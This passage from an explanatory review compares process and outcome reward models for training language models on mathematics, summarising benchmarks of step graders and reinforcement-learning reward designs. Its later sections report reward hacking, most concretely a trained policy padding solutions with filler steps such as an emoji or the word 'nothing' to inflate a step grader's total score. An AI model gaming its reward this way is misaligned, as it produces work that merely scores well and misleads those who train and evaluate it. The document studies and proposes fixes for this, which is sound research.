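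However, the comparison holds the number of solutions constant, not the cost of labeling them. Outside this experiment, step labels of this quality come from paid human labelers, while an answer key can label millions of solutions for almost nothing. The main experiment partly answers this objection, because its PRM beat an ORM trained on ten times as many solutions.

Lightman and colleagues also tested whether choosing solutions carefully, known as active learning, could reduce the number of labels needed. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. They then selected solutions for labelling: 80% were the highest-scoring ones with a wrong answer, and the rest were the highest-scoring ones that remained. They estimate that this made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The estimate comes from the slopes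 of fitted lines, and the result for the largest actively chosen dataset fell slightly below its line. Retraining the small PRM along the way made the results unstable, for reasons the team couldn't find. The method also needs an answer key to identify wrong answers, so it combines process supervision with outcome information.

Since MATH problems circulate online, the team also tested the large graders on recent exams that the underlying model could not have seen in pre-training. These included AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and 12, which are mathematics competitions. Each grader chose among 100 solutions per question.

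| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Overall, the PRM answered about 21 more questions correctly than the ORM. It also led in chemistry and physics, although the step labels covered only mathematics. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the competition problems. The results for individual exams are imprecise because each exam has so few questions; the PRM's large lead in calculus, for example, is a difference of eight questions.

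Safer training methods sometimes make a model less capable, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because they consider it safer and it also improved performance. If we ignore the cost of the labels, their results support the performance claim for a grader that selects among finished solutions. They don't establish it for a policy trained on step scores. The study judged the selected solutions only by their final answers, so it doesn't report whether the PRM's choices had a lower trace error.

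### Why the two studies disagree

Lightman and colleagues think the disagreement comes from differences in the amount of supervision. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only as the number of step labels grew. The numbers from Uesato and colleagues' earlier study fit this account. Their ORM was trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or roughly 680,000 in total, but they had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. PRM800K has step labels for about 75,000.

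The choice of problems probably matters too. Neither team varied the number of step labels on GSM8K, so nobody knows whether more labels would have put the PRM ahead there. Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels help most on hard problems, which would explain the difference, but they found that the PRM led at every level of difficulty within MATH. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices got slightly worse as it had more solutions to choose from, while the PRM's did not.

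Training a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K doesn't guarantee that it will select solutions well. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on it did slightly worse than majority voting. Lightman and colleagues had three advantages over them: a much larger grader, far more solutions to choose from, and step labels for solutions written by the same model that wrote the test solutions.

### Why answer checking became the standard reward

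Despite these results, most reinforcement learning for mathematics now rewards the final answer. Yang and colleagues describe the common setup, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the model's answer with the known one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. This lets developers score very large numbers of solutions without anyone reading them.

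A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, describes how DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero. It applied GRPO to an existing base model with two simple rewards, one for a correct answer or working code and one for following the required format. DeepSeek used no human-written reasoning and no learned reward model for this version. The finished R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time.

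DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons in the company's report:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and developers have to keep retraining it.

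Steps are harder to define and judge in long private reasoning than in GSM8K solutions, where each line is usually one calculation. The objection about reward hacking applies to all learned graders, ORMs as much as PRMs, and DeepSeek gave the same reason for avoiding neural reward models altogether in R1-Zero. DeepSeek's choice is therefore stronger evidence for using simple rules instead of learned scores than for grading answers instead of steps.

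Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies trained on learned scores, whether from an ORM or a PRM, did better than those trained directly on right answers. But they trained for at most five rounds, and DeepSeek was worried about reinforcement learning at large scale, which gives a policy many more chances to find a grader's mistakes. DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning its attempt are also weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since the attempt might have worked with better labels or a different design.

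Rewarding only answers also had a drawback for DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. To fix this, the company collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek therefore ended up supervising the form of the reasoning, though not the validity of its steps.

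### When every answer is wrong

Outcome rewards are weak on hard problems under GRPO because it compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If every solution in a group is wrong, all the rewards equal that average, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. This happens in about 95% of groups if a policy succeeds 1% of the time and writes five solutions per problem.

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a case in which grading only the answers failed badly. They wrote puzzles in which a model has to work out the price of a dish from a chain of 5 to 14 equations about other dishes. They removed a necessary equation from half of the puzzles, which made "Unknown" the correct answer to those. They then used GRPO with outcome rewards to train three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. All three ended up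 scoring the same as a model that always answers "Unknown", with every unanswerable puzzle right and every answerable one wrong. Always answering "Unknown" is right half the time, and the models solved the answerable puzzles too rarely to learn anything better.

Liu and colleagues addressed this by adding one correct worked solution to every group, so that wrong solutions were always compared with a correct one. Accuracy rose from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model. Starting with easier puzzles, which required no worked solutions, also helped two of the three models. They reached 94% and 97% with outcome rewards alone, while the smallest stayed at 50%. The models had lacked correct solutions to learn from, and there are several ways to provide them. The researchers also note that the problem affects algorithms that compare solutions within a group, but not older methods such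 as PPO.

Step rewards are another possible remedy. If four wrong solutions contain one, two, two and three correct steps, rewarding correct steps still gives the best attempt the highest score.

### Whether final answers contain enough information

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome supervision isn't much harder than learning from step rewards.

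The idea resembles working out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items but give only the total. One receipt isn't enough, but many receipts with different combinations of items are. In the same way, Jia and colleagues look for step scores that add up to the known total for each solution. With high probability, the error in estimating how well a new policy will do is at most a constant times:

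H^1.5 × √(C × log(R/δ) / n)

- H is the number of steps in a solution.
- n is the number of solutions in the data.
- R is the number of candidate scoring rules under consideration.
- δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.
- C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the data contains that step in that situation.

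If solutions become twice as long and the other quantities don't change, keeping the same bound requires eight times as many solutions. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the exponential growth researchers had feared. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten steps, it can be about a thousand times as likely to write the whole solution, and older arguments suggested that the amount of data needed would grow with that larger ratio.

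The theorem assumes that the data cover the steps the new policy will take, that the correct scoring rule is among the candidates, and that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards.

Coverage is a demanding condition for language models. C can stay small when many different routes lead to the same situation, as in a board game where different moves produce the same position. For a language model, the situation is usually the whole text so far, and two texts that differ stay different as they get longer. The ratio for the last step is then the ratio for the whole solution, so C can be enormous. The standard guarantees for process supervision also depend on C, so this doesn't overturn the comparison, but the theorem's guarantees may be very weak for both methods on long reasoning.

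The assumption about sums is easy to satisfy if only the answer matters, because the entire reward can be assigned to the final step. But then the theorem applies only to final-answer error, not to trace error. A solution that claims there are "2 days in a day" and still reaches the correct answer, 12, gets full marks, and no amount of such data would teach a model that the claim is wrong.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage process supervision has in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. GRPO's failure on the restaurant puzzles is one such limit.

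They also proved that when step rewards are derived from rollouts, progress (the change in the chance of success) can serve as an ideal reward, whereas likelihood (the chance itself) can lead to a worse policy. Adding up the scores suggests why. A solution's progress scores add up to its final result, 1 or 0, minus the chance of success at the start. That starting chance is the same for every solution to the problem, so a right answer always gets the highest total. With likelihood scores, a model that restates the question twenty times, with an 80% chance of success throughout, collects 16 points without making any progress.

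### Step rewards in a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested step rewards without a learned grader in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K using GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They also tried three mixtures of the two.

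| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Rewarding only steps gave accuracy ten percentage points higher than rewarding only answers. With 1,319 test questions, a gap that large is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. However, Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, so the gap could come partly from luck in training, and they describe it as indicative. The mixture with 10% weight on steps did worse than no step reward. The researchers suspect that the two rewards conflicted, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain this.

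The effect on reasoning is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests, because the detailed results contradict it. The abstract says that rewarding only steps made the reasoning more valid and brought its length closer to that of the reference solutions. But on 45 test questions, only 22% of the reasoning traces were valid after training on steps alone, compared with 40% after training on answers alone and 60% with the mixture that put 90% of the weight on steps. The model trained only on steps also deviated most from the reference length and often contradicted itself. These percentages are rough, since they correspond to 10, 18 and 27 solutions, but they don't support the idea that rewarding individual steps is enough to produce a coherent argument.

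The process reward also gave the model information that the outcome reward did not. It compared each step with a human-written solution, so the model was in effect learning to reproduce that solution's intermediate results, and a valid step from a different method could earn nothing. For example, a reference solution to 4 × 7 + 6 × 7 might calculate 28, 42 and 70. A model that first added 4 and 6 would get 10, which isn't among those results. The experiment therefore tested the effect of rewarding agreement with a known solution, and only indirectly the effect of rewarding valid steps. Developers who have a worked solution for every problem could also train the model to imitate those solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did, but Palandye and colleagues did not test that alternative.

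## How often are learned step graders wrong, and in which direction?

A step grader can err by passing an invalid step (a false acceptance) or by failing a valid one (a false rejection). A single accuracy figure can hide either kind of error. About three-quarters of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, so a grader that passed every step would be right about 75% of the time. Most tests of graders therefore measure accuracy separately on correct and faulty material.

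### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the error-finding test that Zhang and colleagues later used to compare PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. The grader has to find only the first wrong step, if there is one, because it is unclear what counts as correct after a mistake. If a solution calculates x = 2 when x is 3, the next lines may be valid algebra but still be false.

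The team took problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and one of the twelve then divided every solution into steps of similar size. At least three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first mistake in each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and, if necessary, a fifth, to reach three matching answers. It dropped the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The remaining 3,400 have fairly clear-cut labels, so doubtful cases will be more common when graders are in ordinary use.

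The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that did. Labels based on final answers, including rollout labels, are therefore less reliable on harder problems.

The benchmark's F1 score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

- a is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names exactly the right step.
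- b is the share of flawless solutions that it recognises as flawless.

F1 is close to the ordinary average when a and b are similar, but it falls towards zero if either one does. These are the results of three models on Omni-MATH:

| Grader | Flawed solutions (a) | Flawless solutions (b) | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.9% | 98.3% | 49.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 0.8% | 16.4% | 1.6 |
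| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 82.4 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted nearly everything, so it was almost perfect on flawless solutions but useless for finding mistakes, and its F1 is 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever recognised a flawless solution, yet its F1 is almost the same. A one-sided grader gets a low F1 whether it accepts too much or rejects too much, so the score doesn't show the direction of its errors.

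In ProcessBench, accuracy on flawless solutions measures false rejection, since a grader loses a point there only by rejecting valid work. Accuracy on flawed solutions mixes two kinds of error, because a grader can lose a point by passing the whole solution (a false acceptance) or by failing a valid step before the real mistake (a false rejection). ProcessBench therefore has no separate measure of false acceptance.

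In 2024, the open PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested had average F1 scores between 27 and 42, while o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 88. A 72-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team later reached 78.3.

### Grading every step of harder solutions

*PRMBench* (2025) tests for a wider range of faults. Its three sections cover redundant steps (simplicity), different types of error (soundness), and details such as missing conditions and misleading information (sensitivity). It labels every step, so both error rates can be calculated. But a redundant step can be true, so a grader that passes one has not necessarily accepted anything false.

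A language model created the flawed solutions in PRMBench by inserting errors into correct ones. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make naturally. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from recent olympiads. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a grader could not just compare the answer with one it had memorised. Fifty-two annotators graded all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, and each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake. Only 42 solutions had no wrong steps.

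The team tested 29 graders in 2025. Six were PRMs, and the rest were critics, which are general language models told to write an assessment before giving a verdict. The table shows eight of them.

| Grader | Type | Wrong steps accepted | Valid steps rejected | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Critic | 21.3% | 5.7% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 21.4% | 11.9% | 52.5 |
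| gpt-oss-120B | Critic | 38.3% | 5.5% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critic | 56.3% | 2.5% | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Critic | 85.9% | 1.8% | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Critic | 89.9% | 1.6% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 77.9% | 10.5% | 37.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | PRM | 51.7% | 20.0% | 26.0 |

All 29 graders accepted wrong steps at a higher rate than they rejected valid ones, and the weakest critics accepted almost every step. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at one point. Seed-OSS-36B, a critic from ByteDance, accepted the step.

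Some of the false acceptances are less serious than that. A step was marked wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a grader that missed one error could make several false acceptances by accepting later steps that reasoned soundly from it. The 21.3% for GPT-5 therefore doesn't measure how often it overlooks a new mistake.

The direction of the errors also depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. When a solution passes only if every step does, GPT-5 accepted 6.3% of the flawed solutions and rejected 14.3% of the flawless ones. It was too lenient with steps but too strict with solutions. A grader can miss several wrong steps in a flawed solution and still reject it for another, whereas one false rejection is enough to fail a flawless solution. The effect is larger for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which rejected 10.5% of valid steps but 44% of flawless solutions. (The PRM percentages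 don't fit a total of 42 flawless solutions, so they probably come from a smaller sample.)

GPT-5 passed 36 of the 42 flawless solutions and 10 of the 158 flawed ones, so more than a fifth of the solutions it passed contained a wrong step. Its approval was unreliable despite its low rate of accepting flawed solutions, because most of the solutions were flawed.

How the researchers posed the question also affected the scores. When they asked GPT-5 for a verdict on every step and took the first "no" as its answer, its F1 for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7, the best result in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by ten points, but some weaker critics got worse. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so current AI graders may score higher.

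Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions grade their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. It was also worse at catching mistakes in its own solutions than in the other models'. It may be biased towards its own way of reasoning, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's mistakes, so those mistakes may have been subtler.

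On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers see this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison sets a low bar, because a grader that passed every step without checking would be right about the same share of steps as the model had written correctly.

### Overcredit bias

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use the term "overcredit bias" for the tendency to give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. When they tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, on PRMBench, it accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected 4.3% of the valid ones.

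They attribute the bias partly to unbalanced training data. A wrong solution with nine good steps and one bad one contributes nine positive labels and one negative. This is how PRM800K can have mostly positive step labels even though most of its solutions are wrong. Standard training compares the PRM's prediction for each step separately with that step's label, so a PRM that favors "correct" usually matches the label.

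Their remedy, called PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps, one valid and one invalid, that follow the same partial solution. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log σ(score of the valid step − score of the invalid step)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if both steps get the same score and falls to 0.47 if the valid step scores 0.5 higher. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, the PRM learns to rank the two steps, and raising both scores equally doesn't reduce the loss.

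The human labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team took later steps from the same solution and treated them as invalid next steps. In the solution of a quadratic equation, for example, the final root would count as invalid if it appeared before the simplification that leads to it. This increased the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training began with pairs the PRM already separated easily and moved on to closer ones. The team discarded pairs in which the PRM ranked the invalid step higher, which left 132,000.

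| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Valid steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Standard loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM (pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, easy pairs first) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM reduced false acceptance by 22 percentage points but tripled false rejection. It had the better trade-off between the two errors across a range of pass marks, so a stricter pass mark alone does not explain the change. The added pairs may have contributed to the extra rejections. A step that appears early can still be true and follow from what came before, so training a PRM to reject such steps may teach it to penalise any solution that skips a line.

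The results only partly support the idea that unbalanced training data causes false acceptance. Standard training on 132,000 pairs, each with one valid and one invalid step, barely reduced it. The bias could be left over from the PRM's original training, but Zhang and colleagues used their own filtered data for that, and the imbalance in PRM800K doesn't show whether their data were also unbalanced.

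PRISM did not do better on ProcessBench, although the paper's abstract claims that F1 improved on both benchmarks. Judging by the rest of the paper, two column headings in the ProcessBench results appear to be swapped. If so, accuracy on flawed Omni-MATH solutions rose from 54.8% to 57.8%, while accuracy on flawless ones fell from 83.4% to 72.6%. F1 fell slightly, from 66.1 to 64.8.

Agrawal and colleagues accept the extra rejections because they consider false acceptances much more harmful. They give a mathematical argument about best-of-N selection with a grader that simply accepts or rejects each solution. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, and let a be the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts. If it never rejects a correct solution, then as the number of samples grows, the chance of picking a correct one approaches:

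p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

With p at 20% and a at 50%, this limit is 33%, however many solutions the policy writes. If the grader instead never accepts a wrong solution but rejects half of the correct ones, the chance still approaches 100%, because the policy will eventually write a correct solution that the grader accepts. The researchers conclude that false rejections only slow the search down.

That conclusion depends on setting one of the error rates to zero. If r is the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, the limit with both errors is:

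p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p) × a)

In the example above, raising r from zero to 50% lowers the limit from 33% to 20%. False rejections leave fewer correct solutions among the accepted ones, which lowers the limit whenever the grader also accepts some incorrect solutions, as every grader tested here does.

### Scores and written critiques

Critiques can catch mistakes that look plausible at first reading. In one ProcessBench solution, a model claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, tested the claim with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified that step as the first error. A PRM that only outputs a score cannot write out such a test, and its score gives a human reader no reasoning to check.

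Overcredit bias is common among PRMs, but generative PRMs, which are trained to write critiques, don't all err in that direction. On PRMBench, Agrawal and colleagues report that ThinkPRM-7B accepted 49% of the wrong steps and rejected 17% of the valid ones, while GenPRM-7B accepted 26% of the wrong steps and rejected 48% of the valid ones.

Graders that write a critique do not always judge better than those that only give a score. In the Hard2Verify tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an F1 of 16.0 for finding the first error when prompted as a critic, while the score-only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 32.5. The 72-billion-parameter versions scored 16.4 and 37.3. The critics that did well were mostly reasoning models, and they did better with more time to reason. When gpt-oss-120B moved from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its F1 for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6.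 Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick assessments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a grader has to work through a proof in order, so one careful assessment helps more than many quick ones.

A critic's careful reading takes a lot of compute. A score-only PRM can grade all the steps in a single pass through the solution, but a critic has to generate its assessment token by token. The Hard2Verify tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens per assessment. At that limit, grading the 1,860 solutions that Lightman and colleagues used for each problem would take almost 60 million tokens. A critic is more practical when there are only a few solutions to check.

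### Errors with a known location

Human experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this problem by creating the mistakes themselves. They start with a chain of logical steps verified by a symbolic prover, a program that checks formal deductions, and corrupt one step. For most types of error, the prover confirms that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the steps before it. The prover then works out the rest of the chain as if the corrupted step were true. If the original step says that a gate is open, the corrupted step might say that it is closed, and the later steps would follow correctly from the gate being closed. Chi and Wang then translate both chains into ordinary language.

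They tested five general language models on 100 of these chains, each with seven to ten steps.

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error requires more than ordinary step classification. The gap between the two columns is weak evidence for this, because small error rates add up over several steps. To locate a first error in the fifth step, a grader must judge all five steps correctly. If it is 94.1% accurate on each step and its errors are independent, it will do so only 74% of the time. Gemini-3.1's score of 82.5% for finding the first error is no worse than one would expect from its single-step accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly less accurate than Kimi-K2.5 on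 single steps but located three times as many first errors, which is better evidence that the two scores measure different things.

The chains are short logic exercises, not mathematics, and the results don't separate false acceptances from false rejections. Chi and Wang also used such chains as training data. Training on 20,000 examples raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2. The score is still low, but some of what the model learned carried over to mathematics.

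### Reasoning that corrects itself

Suppose a model writes these four lines:

1. The rectangle measures 7 cm by 8 cm.
2. Its area is 7 × 8 = 54 square centimetres.
3. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56.
4. Half of the area is 28 square centimetres.

Line 2 is false, line 3 retracts it, and line 4 is correct. Under the ProcessBench rules, the first error is in line 2, whether or not a later line retracts it. If a PRM correctly gives line 2 a low score, multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one gives the whole solution a low score too. The solution is then rejected for a mistake that its conclusion doesn't depend on.

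The grader can't ignore line 2 either, because it has to check that the correction took effect. If line 4 had given half the area as 27, the model would have announced a correction but kept using the old number. In long reasoning, a model may withdraw a mistake many lines later, and the grader has to work out which lines in between relied on it. Some lines aren't claims at all. For example, a model may write "suppose x is even" to test an assumption that is likely to fail.

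The main benchmarks hardly test these skills. Solutions in ProcessBench average five to nine steps, and Hard2Verify instructed its models to write orderly, exam-style proofs. The error rates above therefore apply to solutions written for a reader, not to long private reasoning.

Gan and colleagues tried to handle this problem with a PRM that estimates whether each step breaks a valid solution or repairs a broken one. Human-labelled data contain few examples of repairs, so they tested the estimates by having another language model, Qwen3-32B, label about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. The PRM generally gave higher repair scores to the steps that Qwen3-32B labelled as repairs. This shows agreement between the two models, but both could mistake the same false correction for a repair.

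Another version, which could never treat a mistake as repaired, scored only slightly lower on ProcessBench (64.5 instead of 65.8), but that benchmark gives no credit for recognising a repair. In beam search, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9% with this version.

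## What does a model learn when step scores become its reward?

If a PRM overrates a bad step when choosing among finished solutions, the result is one wrong pick. In reinforcement learning, the same error can spread because the policy learns to write more of the kinds of steps the PRM overrates. How fast the error spreads depends on the PRM's accuracy and on the formula that combines the step scores into one reward.

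### One training update

Suppose the policy writes two solutions to a problem. The first has three sound steps and then a mistake, and a PRM scores the steps +0.6, +0.6, +0.6 and −0.9. The second is correct and has only two steps, which the PRM scores +0.4 each. (The scores are invented, and this PRM gives negative scores to steps that look wrong.)

For every token, the training algorithm has to settle whether to make it more or less probable, and by how much. It uses a number called the advantage, which measures how much better things went after the token than a baseline, usually some kind of average. In the formula that Yang and colleagues give, the update moves the policy's parameters in the direction of:

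average of [advantage × gradient of log(probability of the text)]

The gradient is the change in the policy's parameters that would make the text more probable. Training moves the parameters in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. A step's progress is an advantage whose baseline is the chance of success before the step.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, includes a version for step scores:

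- normalised score = (step score − mean of all step scores in the group) / standard deviation of all step scores in the group
- advantage of a token = sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps in that solution

A return is the sum of rewards from some point onwards. The six scores in the example have a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.54.

| Step | Score | Normalised score | Advantage |
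|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution, step 1 | +0.6 | +0.59 | −0.43 |
| Wrong solution, step 2 | +0.6 | +0.59 | −1.02 |
| Wrong solution, step 3 | +0.6 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| Wrong solution, step 4 | −0.9 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Correct solution, step 1 | +0.4 | +0.22 | +0.43 |
| Correct solution, step 2 | +0.4 | +0.22 | +0.22 |

Both steps of the correct solution become more probable. All four steps of the wrong one become less probable, including the three sound ones, because each step's advantage includes the scores of all later steps. Penalizing the sound steps makes sense if an early choice caused the later failure, but it discourages good work if the last step was just a slip.

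The algorithm also limits how far one update can go. For each token, GRPO maximises:

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL

The ratio is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a well-rewarded token's probability by more than 20% adds nothing more to the objective. KL measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

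*DeepSeekMath* reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO did better on two benchmarks when rewarded with step scores than with one score per solution. Both kinds of score came from learned reward models, so the experiment doesn't compare step scores with a plain answer check. The paper also warns that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, although it says about 20% of the annotations are wrong even in PRM800K.

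### Why adding up scores rewards padding

Before normalisation, the wrong solution's scores add up to 0.9 and the correct solution's to 0.8. An algorithm that compares these totals would reinforce the wrong solution. Comparing the lowest scores instead, −0.9 for the wrong solution and +0.4 for the correct one, ranks the correct solution higher.

GRPO also ranks this pair correctly, because it subtracts the group's mean from each score before adding. But every step that scores above the mean still raises the total, so the policy can increase its total by writing more such steps. If the wrong solution had seven steps at +0.6 before its mistake instead of three, GRPO would rank it above the correct one.

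Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of padding in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO that gets its baseline from a separately trained network. They rewarded the model for each right answer and added the scores of a PRM trained on rollout labels. The model learned to write long strings of very short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Much later in the solution, it wrote steps that were just an emoji or the word "nothing". The PRM gave these only 0.1 to 0.2, but no score was below zero, so each one still raised the total. The whole solution collected 146 points. A right answer was worth 5 in this setup, so a handful of highly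 rated filler steps earned as much reward as solving the problem.

The researchers confirmed the cause by editing reference solutions. Adding nonsense steps to the end, or repeating a step in the middle, raised the PRM's total score far above that of the original solution. Subtracting a fixed penalty for every step did not prevent this.

They then tested two repairs. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

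reward of a step = min(score − η, 0)

With η at 0.9, a step scored 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.5 gets −0.4. Filler steps can no longer add to the total reward, but the policy may learn to write fewer steps because step rewards can lower the total and never raise it.

The other repair, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. It leaves the second-to-last step's score unchanged and gives the last step no process reward, since the answer check already covers it. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their rewards become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's original score, so later filler can't increase the return of an earlier step. Delta differs from a reward for progress, which would subtract the previous step's score instead.

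| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Right answers | 30.6% |
| Right answers + ORM scores | 30.6% |
| Right answers + step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers + normalised step scores | 29.7%, later 12.4% |
| Right answers + Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers + Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Training on raw step scores cut the model's accuracy by more than half after the first of five passes through the data. Normalising the scores as in *DeepSeekMath* delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, which fits the arithmetic above. The ORM made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the answer check already determines.

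Training with Clip and Delta together beat rewarding right answers alone by less than one percentage point. The two repairs clearly stopped the damage, but such a small gain is weak evidence that step scores added much. Gao and colleagues also tried the combination on five other Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it beat rewarding right answers alone on nearly every measure, so the small benefit is probably real.

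### Grading a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that addition is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. They point out a mismatch: researchers who use a PRM to select solutions often go by the lowest step score, while standard reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too:

- up to and including the worst step, return = the solution's lowest step score
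- after the worst step, return = 0

In the example, all four steps of the wrong solution get a return of −0.9. The sound steps are still penalised, much as they would be if the program checked only the answer, but they can't make up for the mistake.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the addition and reweight the scores beforehand:

new score = score × exp(−score / T) / (sum of exp(−score / T) over all steps)

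Lower scores get more weight. With T at 0.1, the value they used, the −0.9 gets practically all the weight and the three scores of +0.6 shrink to almost nothing. The new scores add up to a value between the lowest and highest original scores, so a solution can't accumulate points by being longer.

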